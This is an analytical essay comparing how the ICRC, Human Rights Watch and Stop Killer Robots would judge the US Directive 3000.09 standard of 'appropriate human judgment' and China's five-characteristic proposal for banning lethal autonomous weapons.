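# How Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots and the Red Cross judge American and Chinese standards of human control over weapons

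## The limits that the ICRC and the campaigners want

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Governments have discussed at the UN since 2014 whether such weapons need their own rules. The United States requires its weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". China proposes to prohibit only a class of weapons that it defines by five characteristics. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign want a treaty with more specific limits, which are the criteria for judging the two national standards.

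### How the weapons work

Some warships carry air defence systems that can shoot down incoming missiles without an order for each shot. Once a crew member switches the system on, its sensors scan the surroundings and its software compares the readings with a "target profile". This is a set of technical indicators, such as shape, speed, direction or radar signature, that represents the kind of thing the crew wants to hit. When a reading matches, the system fires. The crew has decided to shoot down missiles in general, but has not chosen the specific missile or the exact time and place of the strike. Under the ICRC's (2021) definition, a weapon is not autonomous if a person chooses the specific target.

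The gap matters little at sea when a missile is closing in. It matters more with a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds something that matches its target profile. Its user may not know which vehicle it will hit, where, or who will be nearby when it strikes.

The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts even landmines as crude autonomous weapons. It excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target that a person has picked, as well as software that only advises a commander. Many remote-controlled weapons can already find and track targets, and the ICRC pointed out in 2021 that a software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, would let them fire on their own as well. The UN talks and China use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The ICRC's own definition leaves out "lethal", and Privacy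 International (2026) records an objection that the word limits scrutiny of these weapons.

### The law, the talks and the three organisations

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and military objects from civilian ones. They may not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. They must also take precautions, including calling off an attack once it becomes apparent that it would break these rules. These duties bind people, not machines. Commanders must therefore judge an attack in its particular circumstances, which is difficult with an autonomous weapon because they don't know some of those circumstances.

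States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose parties can add protocols on particular weapons. In 1995 they used a protocol to ban blinding lasers before any army had fielded them. The parties decide by consensus, so one determined objector can block a proposal. Stop Killer Robots (2025) therefore thought the parties were unlikely ever to agree to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons. Magnus Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that they stopped short of doing so in November 2026.

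The ICRC, founded in 1863, is a neutral organization, not a campaign group. The Geneva Conventions originated with it, and its mission to promote and strengthen humanitarian law has long included preparatory work for new weapons treaties. On autonomous weapons, it addresses "States" in general. In 2021 it acknowledged that "some States" think national measures are enough, without naming them. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a legal paper of some twenty pages, mentions the United States and China only in footnotes. Applying the criteria in these papers to the American or Chinese standard therefore produces an inference, not something the ICRC has said.

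Human Rights Watch, a non-governmental organisation that investigates abuses, criticises governments by name. With six other groups it founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign in October 2012, and the coalition now has more than 300 member organisations by its own count. Human Rights Watch endorses the campaign's call for a treaty as one of its members, so their agreement with each other is weak evidence for the views they share, and their agreement with the ICRC is stronger evidence.

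### The ICRC's position of May 2021

The ICRC first raised concerns publicly in 2011 and began asking for international limits in 2015, but it left open whether these should be law, policy or shared practice. On 12 May 2021 it called for law, asking states to adopt two prohibitions and binding limits on every autonomous weapon the prohibitions don't cover.

One prohibition would cover unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects users cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. Customary law already forbids weapons that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit. If the people responsible for a weapon cannot tell what will trigger it, they can neither direct it at such an objective nor limit its effects. They also cannot explain afterwards why it struck a particular person, so it is hard to hold anyone to account.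 The ICRC worries most about machine learning, because its workings are opaque and a system that goes on learning may change its own targeting criteria during use. This prohibition is probably the least controversial part of the ICRC's position, since it mostly spells out existing law. But the ICRC concedes that all autonomous weapons are unpredictable to some degree, so the prohibition's scope depends heavily on the word "sufficiently", for which the position sets no threshold.

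The other prohibition would cover anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which are designed or used to target people directly. The ICRC gives a legal and an ethical reason for this prohibition.

The legal argument is that a person's protection depends on context and can change within seconds. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, which they can do in countless ways. Soldiers gain protection when they surrender, or when wounds or sickness put them out of action. A target profile cannot capture all this, and a commander's assumptions at launch may be out of date by the time the weapon fires. The ICRC concluded that it was "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations.

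The ICRC argues on ethical grounds that only people have moral agency, and that a decision to kill made without human deliberation fails to recognise the dignity of the person killed. Such a decision also removes the chance that a soldier will hold fire even when the law would permit a shot.

The line runs through the trigger, not through the harm. An autonomous weapon that homes in on a crewed tank will kill the crew, yet it falls outside this prohibition because the tank set it off. The ICRC says that its ethical concerns extend to any autonomous weapon that endangers people, and are merely most acute where people are the targets. So the prohibition is narrower than the argument behind it, and the remaining limits have to deal with the rest:

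- **Type of target.** Autonomous weapons should strike, for instance, only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, military radars and warships. A warship remains a lawful target from one hour to the next. A lorry that carried soldiers this morning may carry refugees now.
- **Duration, area and scale.** The longer a weapon operates, the wider it roams and the more often it can strike, the likelier it is that the facts have changed since someone activated it. Tight limits let the user judge a specific attack.
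- **Situation of use.** Forces should use the weapons where there are no civilians or civilian objects, for example on the high seas far from shipping lanes, or inside a fenced compound. Elsewhere a bus might match the profile of a troop carrier, and bystanders might be near a genuine target.
- **Human supervision.** Someone should be able to watch the weapon, step in and switch it off in time. Without that, nobody can carry out the duty to suspend an attack that has become unlawful.

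According to the ICRC, armed forces already observed most of these limits in 2021. They generally used autonomous weapons against military objects, for short periods, away from civilians and with an operator watching. The proposal would therefore turn existing practice into law, but it would also constrain states that plan to go further. The ICRC saw military interest and investment moving towards more mobile weapons, more kinds of target and use in cities.

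### What the later papers add

The ICRC restated its legal case in October 2025 in a position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). The version it posted in March 2026, dated December 2025, adds only an executive summary and editorial updates. The recommendations are broadly the same as in 2021, but the reasoning goes further.

The most consequential step in the ICRC's argument is its claim that an attack begins when a commander activates the weapon, rather than when something later triggers it. The ICRC argues this because only people can make the legal assessments, and after activation no person is choosing. The commander must therefore be satisfied, before switching the weapon on, that every strike it might carry out will be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time until the weapon stops. Nobody could do that for a weapon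 roaming a city for a day. A commander could do it only if the targets, the area and the time were tightly constrained, so on this reading the 2021 limits look more like conditions for obeying existing law than policy preferences. The ICRC acknowledges, however, that views differ on what counts as an attack and when it starts, and a state that rejects its reading can reject much of what follows from it.

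The paper also says that sensors may register much the same movement when one soldier lays down a rifle to surrender and another raises one to shoot. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states understand it as surrender and others only as a request to talk. If a force used weapons that cannot recognise surrender or helplessness, particularly in swarms, a battle could end with no survivors. The ICRC argues that this may breach the old rule against denying quarter, which prohibits fighting on the basis that nobody will be left alive.

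A commander cannot excuse civilian harm by saying that an autonomous weapon acted too fast for anyone to intervene. If another weapon was feasible and would have left time to prevent the harm, the duty of precaution may have required the commander to use it instead.

In 2021 the ICRC suggested limits on targets "such as" a restriction to military objectives by nature, and it now asks for that restriction outright. It has become more flexible on supervision, and would accept an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism where human intervention is not feasible. The paper leaves detailed discussion of ethics, policing and the spread of the weapons to other work, so its case against anti-personnel weapons rests mainly on the risk that using them would break the law.

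By the summer of 2026 the CCW's expert group had a draft text for a future agreement. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed it as a sufficient basis for negotiations, but noted that it did not prohibit anti-personnel weapons and no longer included a restriction to military objectives by nature. These are two of the most restrictive limits the ICRC wants, and it proposed wording for both. Its anti-personnel clause would prohibit LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that echoes the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. The ICRC gave as further reasons for that clause that police forces might adopt such weapons and that armed groups or criminals might get hold of them.

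The UN's leadership has joined the ICRC in asking for a treaty. In the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* of October 2023, António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, urged states to conclude negotiations on binding rules by 2026. On 25 August 2026, with negotiations still not under way, they renewed the appeal through the ICRC and warned that the world was "dangerously close" to machines autonomously targeting humans. Neither appeal asked for a ban on all autonomous weapons, and the ICRC does not want one. In an advocacy paper that June, the ICRC (2026) wrote that the aim is to prevent the use of "the most unacceptable ones".

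### Meaningful human control

The campaigners build their treaty around a single standard, "meaningful human control", which means, roughly, that people understand the weapon, decide on the attack and can limit or stop it. Human Rights Watch (2024) divides the standard into decision-making components, such as whether the user understands how the system works; technological components, notably predictability and reliability; and operational components, above all restrictions on the time and space in which the weapon operates. The list is open-ended, so the standard can cover new technology, but people can also disagree about what satisfies it.

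Human Rights Watch therefore proposes a treaty with a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. The treaty would prohibit weapons that inherently lack such control and weapons that target people. For other weapons, it would set positive obligations, which are steps governments must take to keep control meaningful in practice. Stop Killer Robots also wants both prohibitions and regulations, and its examples of weapons to prohibit include those for which nobody can limit where or how long they operate.

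Much of this matches the ICRC's position in different words. All three organisations start from practically the same definition of the weapons, accept that some of these weapons may remain in use, and want binding rules. The campaigners treat understanding and predictability, which the ICRC protects with its first prohibition, as components of control. The vocabulary has also converged. The ICRC's 2021 position used the phrase "human control and judgement", while its *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, calls on states in its headline to preserve "meaningful human control".

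The campaigners want broader limits than the ICRC does. Human Rights Watch wants the prohibitions to apply in peace as well as war, because it expects police and border forces to use these weapons too, and human rights law allows force only when it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. It would ban production as well as development and use, and it suggests reporting duties and a way to verify compliance. It also places more emphasis on dignity and discrimination. It argues that a weapon that selects people by weight, heat or sound reduces them to data points, however accurate the sensor.

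On the battlefield, however, the ICRC is stricter. Human Rights Watch's 2024 submission has no rule that limits autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, or that keeps the weapons away from civilians altogether. A state that used such a weapon near a town could conceivably meet a general test of meaningful control, but it could not meet the ICRC's limits.

Human Rights Watch and the ICRC have also differed over tactics. In 2024 Human Rights Watch called negotiations in the CCW "impossible" and wanted to move to a forum where no single state could block them. Its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) instead urged CCW parties to adopt their draft and start negotiating. Human Rights Watch still wanted a prohibition of weapons that target people but said this could wait for the negotiations, while the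 ICRC was asking for it to go into the draft straight away.

### The objection to banning anti-personnel weapons

Proponents of autonomous weapons argue that machines will comply with humanitarian law "better than humans", and some add that they will be more precise. They make this argument about autonomous weapons in general, but it applies most strongly to the proposed ban on those that target people. Soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and they shoot people they should not. If machines made fewer such mistakes, a ban would lead to more deaths.

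The ICRC replies that the proper comparison is between people using weapons against targets they choose and people using weapons against targets they do not specifically choose. Autonomous weapons do not replace human responsibility, it argues, because a person still launches them. It expects commanders to find the effects of an attack harder to anticipate when they have not chosen the specific target. It also considers such attacks less precise, because the user knows less about what the weapon will hit, and when and where.

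The reply is right about responsibility, but it does not fully answer the objection. Which of the two practices harms more protected people is an empirical question, and the ICRC answers it from how the weapons work, without casualty data. Its examples of surrender and injury make a strong case against weapons that rely on generalised target profiles, but a weaker one against a hypothetical system that could interpret such situations as well as a soldier can. The ICRC's own wording, "difficult to envisage", does not completely rule out exceptions.

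Two other arguments fill part of that gap. The ethical case does not depend on error rates, because if it is wrong for a machine process to decide who dies, making the process more accurate does not make it right. This will not persuade someone who thinks that saving more lives is what matters. The ICRC also points out that states have never limited treaty bans to weapons that nobody could use lawfully. They have weighed military usefulness against humanitarian risk, as they did with anti-personnel mines, and the bans that worked best came before armies had the weapon.

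In 2021 the ICRC knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use apart from landmines, but it is not certain that this is still true. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes a UN panel, which reported earlier that year that drones or autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had "hunted down" retreating fighters and supply convoys in Libya in 2020. The panel did not specify which of the two it meant, and the passage does not establish that a Kargu-2 was selecting its own targets at the time or that it struck a person.

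## The American standard of "appropriate human judgment" and its critics

The American standard first appeared in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), a policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The latest public version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the department, which his administration calls the Department of War, to update the directive within 90 days, or by about 3 September, and to review it every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending on 24 July, and the department does not appear to have published one by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

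### What the directive requires

The central clause requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It concerns what the design allows and does not specify when people exercise their judgment. They may do so once, when they decide to activate the weapon in a certain area for a certain time, and nobody has to approve each attack.

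Other provisions are more concrete. The department must test the weapons under realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. Anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must follow the law of war.

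The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or mines, although the ICRC's definition includes landmines. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it seems to exclude software that recommends targets to a commander.

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it does not prohibit the development of "any particular weapon system" but sets requirements.

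### How the senior review works

The main safeguard is a review by senior officials, and whether a weapon needs one depends first on who selects its targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on a particular formation of enemy tanks chosen by an operator is therefore semi-autonomous, while a loitering munition that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because all the tanks of one model do not count as a specific group.

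An autonomous weapon normally needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Before development they check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate levels of judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. If the Department of Defense later substantially changes the algorithms, the intended targets or the setting, the weapon has to go through the process again. In its account of the 2023 update, the department stressed that this process is in addition to the testing and oversight that every weapon gets.

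Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that operators supervise and that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, provided they engage only objects;
- weapons that operators supervise and that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
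- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

Warships' air defence systems belong to the second group. An anti-personnel autonomous weapon fits none of the four groups, so it needs the senior review unless the deputy secretary of defense waives it. Any of the four reviewing officials can request a waiver "in cases of urgent military need". On a plain reading, the waiver removes only the senior review. The requirements for appropriate judgment, testing and a legal review are in other parts of the directive and remain in force.

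### What counts as appropriate

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic have reviewed both versions of the directive. Their *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, from April 2013, welcomed the directive as the first public policy of its kind in any country. By default, the 2012 directive let unsupervised autonomous weapons use only non-lethal force, and only against objects. The review called this "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons. This was generous, because the directive already let senior officials approve weapons outside those limits. By 2023 the two groups wrote, more accurately, that the directive does not absolutely prohibit any autonomous weapon.

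Their longest-standing complaint is that the department has never defined an "appropriate" level of judgment. In 2013 they asked whether one operator who managed a dozen weapons and could step in would meet the standard. Ten years later Human Rights Watch found the phrase unchanged and added that it was unclear who decides.

The United States says the vagueness is deliberate. In a working paper on human-machine interaction submitted to the CCW's expert group in August 2018, it argued that no fixed level of human judgment suits every context, because the right level can differ between weapons, settings, and even functions of the same weapon. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has only seconds to respond, and might lose the ship if someone had to approve each shot. A commander sending a munition over a town usually has more time and needs to find out more.

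This is a good argument against a single fixed level, but it does not explain why there is no minimum. The directive gives no example of a level that would be too low, and it doesn't answer the question about the dozen weapons. The complaint about who decides is weaker, because the directive names the officials who must verify that the level is appropriate for any weapon that goes to senior review. But an outsider cannot predict what they will accept, or tell afterwards whether they applied the standard strictly.

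Some senators want to make the phrase more specific. A June bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require the secretary of defense to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and consistently monitor the AI-enabled autonomous weapons they deploy. That is a stronger duty than designing a weapon so that people can exercise judgment. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a framework that a Senate panel approved in the summer of 2026 would require that operators can supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the system records how it selected targets. So a rule can set a minimum without prescribing the same human role for every weapon, which is the strongest reason to think this criticism holds despite the American reply.

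### "Judgment" instead of "control"

The United States has repeatedly objected to the word "control" in the UN talks. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic prefer it because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to stop a weapon from doing harm. They therefore considered it a bad sign that the 2023 revision deleted several references to control. A Pentagon official told them at a briefing that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment, and that it was "cleaner" to drop it.

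The 2018 paper gives a better reason, which is that a person can have full control over a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment, for example by reflexively pressing a button to approve every strike the system recommends. On this view, requiring a person to approve each attack might not lead to better decisions.

The example shows that control is not enough, but control may still be necessary. A commander may think carefully before launching a weapon and then be unable to stop it when a school bus drives into the area. The directive partly addresses this worry. Operators must have procedures for deactivating the system, and the directive incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. But the directive does not require anyone to watch the weapon throughout an attack. Its definition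 of an autonomous weapon covers both supervised and unsupervised systems, and officials can approve either.

The disagreement is partly about the word "control" and partly about supervision. The American government does not always avoid the word. The June 2026 memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and take corrective action as needed. The choice of word therefore matters less than the critics suggest, but their objection about supervision still stands.

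Some of their evidence from the text is also weak. The best-known deletion is a phrase about failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". It referred to hackers or enemies taking over a weapon and had little to do with how much control its own operators have. The 2023 text still requires protection against tampering and outside interference.

Human Rights Watch and the clinic also feared that a new definition of "unintended engagement" no longer covered harm to civilians who were not themselves the target. They quoted only the first part of the definition. The full text still includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage" beyond what the law of war permits. They also noted the change from "shall" to "will", which follows the Pentagon's style guide.

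Their criticism of the testing standard was stronger. The 2012 directive aimed to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimise failures, whereas the 2023 version asks for "sufficient confidence" that they are, and adds that minimising failures does not mean reducing risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets". The new wording is reasonable for a military that intends to use the weapons, and no test could guarantee safety. In 2013 the critics themselves doubted that tests could recreate a realistic battlefield with an enemy who adapts. But the department gets to decide how much confidence is sufficient, as it already decides how much judgment is appropriate.

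### Waivers and secrecy

Both reviews objected that officials can waive the safeguards for urgent military need, which the directive does not define. The waiver's limited scope partly answers this criticism, since a weapon that skips the senior review must still meet the basic standard. But many needs are urgent in wartime, and a second look would be especially useful for a weapon fielded in a hurry. The 2023 text does not require the department to disclose a waiver or set an expiry date for one.

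The public also has very little evidence of how the review works. In 2019, more than six years after the Pentagon created the review, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Asked in January 2023 whether that had changed, an official told civil society groups that he could not comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the department was still disclosing no more that autumn.

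There are innocent explanations. The department may have been developing few weapons that need a review, and armed forces have good reasons not to publish the details of new weapons. But the department could release the number of reviews, approvals, refusals and waivers each year without describing any weapon. This criticism holds up best of all, because the standard is undefined, so what it requires depends on how officials apply it, and the record of that is secret.

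Some experts thought the 2023 changes would speed up weapons programs. The revision added a flow chart and a working group to advise on reviews, which made a vague process clear enough for a project manager to follow. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the revision was "meant to give a green light to commanders and project managers". But a clear procedure also makes the review harder to overlook, and the 2023 text states that a modified weapon may need a new review. That answers an older complaint that drones designed for surveillance had escaped proper scrutiny when the armed forces put weapons on them.

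### Why it bans nothing

Human Rights Watch and the clinic object most to the lack of prohibitions. They want American law, like the treaty they propose, to ban weapons without meaningful human control and weapons that target people. They accept that the exemption for defence against missiles "may be legitimate". But the directive distinguishes between people and objects mainly by loosening the rules for weapons that attack objects, and it still allows weapons that target people if officials approve them.

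According to Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots has endorsed these treaty elements at least in part. The directive falls short of them, though this is an inference from the campaign's general position. The directive would also fail the ICRC's criteria because it neither bans anti-personnel autonomous weapons nor restricts other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

The United States replies that the law of war already prohibits indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, whatever the weapon. The directive also requires a legal review of each weapon and training for operators in using it lawfully. The ICRC agrees that existing law applies, but the two sides dispute whether its general rules are specific enough when a commander doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit. Under the directive, Pentagon lawyers and commanders settle that question case by case. That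 may work well if they are careful, but other states cannot check whether they are, and the Pentagon can change its policy at any time.

American officials also argue that autonomy can spare civilians. The June 2026 memorandum lists precise operations "that minimize harm to civilians" among the benefits of AI. An earlier American paper for the UN talks, from March 2018, gave examples such as munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves and software that makes commanders more aware of civilians nearby. Neither requires a weapon to select its own targets, so a ban on certain autonomous weapons would not forfeit these benefits. The same paper argued that automated target selection itself could make strikes more accurate. That is the best American argument against prohibition, but it depends on how the weapons perform in combat, and there is little public evidence about that.

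The United States also prefers flexibility in diplomacy. In 2021 it proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support. In a working paper of 4 November 2026 for the CCW's review conference (CCW/CONF.VII/WP.2), it proposed five years of work on a nonbinding instrument. Such an instrument could spread good practice and might attract states that would never sign a treaty. But it would not create the legal prohibitions the critics want, and the directive would remain the most detailed constraint on American forces.

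### Sales abroad, the CIA and the police

The directive allows the United States to sell or transfer autonomous weapons to other countries. Human Rights Watch and the clinic warned in 2013 that the United States would then lose exclusive control over them. They said the weapons might reach armed groups, or rulers who would use them against their own people without fearing that soldiers would refuse to fire.

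Transfers do have to pass the existing controls on sensitive technology, and the under secretary for policy approves the department's position on each. These controls can stop a sale to an untrustworthy buyer, but they help less after a sale. The criticism is therefore still partly valid, because although a sold weapon keeps its built-in limits, the American standard also relies on training, doctrine and rules of engagement, which the directive does not oblige the buyer to adopt.

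Critics correctly point out that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which has carried out drone strikes, or the police and border forces. This is hardly a fault in the directive, because a Defense Department policy can bind only that department. The critics acknowledged this in 2013, and their real objection is to the lack of a policy for the whole government. The June 2026 memorandum partly fills that gap. It applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces, and it requires the AI they use to be reliable and controllable. However, it does not extend the "appropriate levels" clause or the senior review to the CIA, and it does not cover ordinary policing.

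### The push for military AI in 2026

In 2013 Human Rights Watch and the clinic predicted that voluntary restraint might not last if rivals began to deploy such weapons. The American government now describes military AI as a race. In a Department of War (2026) AI strategy dated 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

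Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that this strategy "apparently removed" the requirement of appropriate human judgment. The strategy's public text does not support that claim. It mentions neither the directive nor human judgment, although the strategy also has a classified annex. The public text does threaten the review process. In it, Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that may waive any requirement not set by statute. The directive is not a statute, so the board might be able to waive its requirements. The under secretary for research and engineering, who sets up the board, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

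Hegseth also told the department to write "any lawful use" into its contracts for AI services. In February the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons, and Hegseth directed that the company be designated a "supply chain risk". If suppliers cannot limit how the department uses their products, the department's own limits matter more.

The update that Trump ordered in June could change those limits. The CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, notes that the directive now has a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Yearly reviews could keep the rules in step with the technology, but also make it easier to loosen them a little at a time. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) focused on the 90-day deadline, warning in a letter to Hegseth that a rushed revision might weaken testing and lead to attacks on friendly troops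 or civilians. An adversary might even provoke such an incident in the hope that an ally would then close its bases to American forces. The Senate panel's framework would put the existing review into law, so that neither Hegseth nor the board could waive it unless the statute allowed it.

The reviewers' workload may also grow. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 30 September that Hegseth wanted a new command to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces and to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". It is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo described in December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The 2023 directive covers all combatant commands, so it would bind this one too, and the four senior officials who share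 the approval of weapons would be outside the command. But the command is meant to field large numbers of unmanned systems quickly. Many may be semi-autonomous and exempt. For the rest, the officials would have to decide more often, and under more pressure, whether the human role is appropriate.

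## China's narrow definition and its critics

The American directive sets one flexible standard for autonomous weapons and prohibits none of them. China has said since 2016 that it would support binding rules, and in 2022 it proposed to prohibit a class of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Critics of China's position mostly object that this class would contain too few weapons.

### How the definition developed

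In its *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), China insisted on an agreed definition before discussing anything else, but did not offer one. It wanted the definition to state strictly what part people must play. It dismissed both "human judgement", the American term, and "meaningful human control", the campaigners' term, as vague.

China's account of the risks was close to that of the campaigners. It doubted that such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, thought they could not judge proportionality, and expected that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for their use. It also argued that national reviews of new weapons could not solve these problems, because the reviews differ from state to state and their findings are not binding. It therefore supported a binding protocol on the use of LAWS, similar to the CCW's protocol on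 blinding lasers.

China listed its five characteristics in a paper for the UN talks of April 2018. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, pointed out that this paper no longer supported a new protocol and only stressed the relevance of existing legal norms. Yet on 13 April, a few days after the paper's release, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. When Stop Killer Robots asked what the ban would cover, the delegation said use, but not development or production, according to the campaign's account of the meeting, *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018). On the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

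A ban on use alone would let armies build, stockpile and train with the weapons, and then rely on restraint in wartime. The blinding laser protocol has a similar weakness, since it prohibits use and transfer but not production. China may also have changed its position. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, report that in 2021 China supported an agreement not to develop fully autonomous weapons that people cannot suspend at any time.

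The fullest statement of the Chinese position is China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). China proposed a legal instrument to "prohibit" unacceptable weapons, without specifying whether this meant only their use. It described them by the same five characteristics as in 2018:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries a sufficient lethal payload.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
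- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop it once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims whatever the conditions, the scenario or the target.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

In 2018 China used these characteristics to define LAWS as a whole, so a weapon without them fell outside the talks. In 2022 it used them to describe only the weapons to prohibit, and added a class of "acceptable" weapons for states to regulate. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution.

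### Does a weapon need all five characteristics?

A drone that hunts people in a city, kills whomever it finds, accepts no further orders and teaches itself new tactics would have all five characteristics. If its engineers added a recall command, it would lose the third characteristic because somebody could stop it, even if nobody ever sent the command. They could also freeze its software, which would remove the fifth, or give it a crude target profile, so that it no longer killed regardless of target. If an unacceptable weapon must have all five characteristics, any one of these changes would take the drone out of the prohibited class.

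Even an ordinary anti-personnel landmine would fall outside China's definition because it does not learn, although it kills without human intervention, nobody can call it off, and it explodes under anyone who steps on it. The ICRC, by contrast, would prohibit an autonomous weapon if its effects are too unpredictable or if it targets people.

The fourth characteristic, indiscriminate effect, further weakens the proposal. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a ban on using only weapons with all five characteristics would outlaw little or nothing that is lawful today. It could add something if it also covered development.

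China wrote in its 2022 paper that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons should "include but not limited to" the five. This could mean that other features might also make a weapon unacceptable, which would broaden the class. But it could equally mean that a weapon must have all five and perhaps others, which would narrow the class further. Some Chinese scholars paraphrase the wording in a way that fits the second reading. *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that unacceptable weapons "should meet, but not be limited to" the five characteristics.

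The next paragraph of the 2022 paper also favours the narrow reading, because there China proposes a treaty against weapons "with all of the five characteristics". Strictly speaking, this means that having all five is sufficient for a ban, not that each is necessary. But China proposes no treaty ban on any other weapons in the paper. The narrow reading is therefore right about what China has offered so far, although the words "not limited to" would allow it to offer more.

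China wanted to sort autonomous weapons into just two classes, but its definitions also leave a gap between them. A loitering munition that finds vehicles using a target profile, does not learn during use and has no recall command would fall into that gap. It lacks two of the five characteristics, so it isn't clearly unacceptable, but nobody can suspend it, so it isn't acceptable either. If China treated every weapon that fails the "acceptable" test as unacceptable, its ban would come quite close to the one Human Rights Watch wants on weapons without meaningful human control. The 2022 paper does not settle whether China would do this, and that question matters more than the exact wording of any of the five characteristics.

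### What the campaigners have said about China

In April 2018, Stop Killer Robots added China to its list of countries calling for a ban. The campaign's *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2020) still included China among thirty such countries, but with an asterisk beside its name.

Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), a survey of 97 countries' positions, was blunter. It called China's exclusion of development and production "unsurprising", because China was among the countries most advanced in pursuing such weapons. It added that China had not explicitly repeated its call for a ban treaty since 2018. Human Rights Watch asks every state to prohibit development and production as well as use, so this was a direct criticism of China, and a fair one given China's position in 2018. But the survey's entry on China is a single paragraph that does not mention the five characteristics,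 which China had published more than two years earlier.

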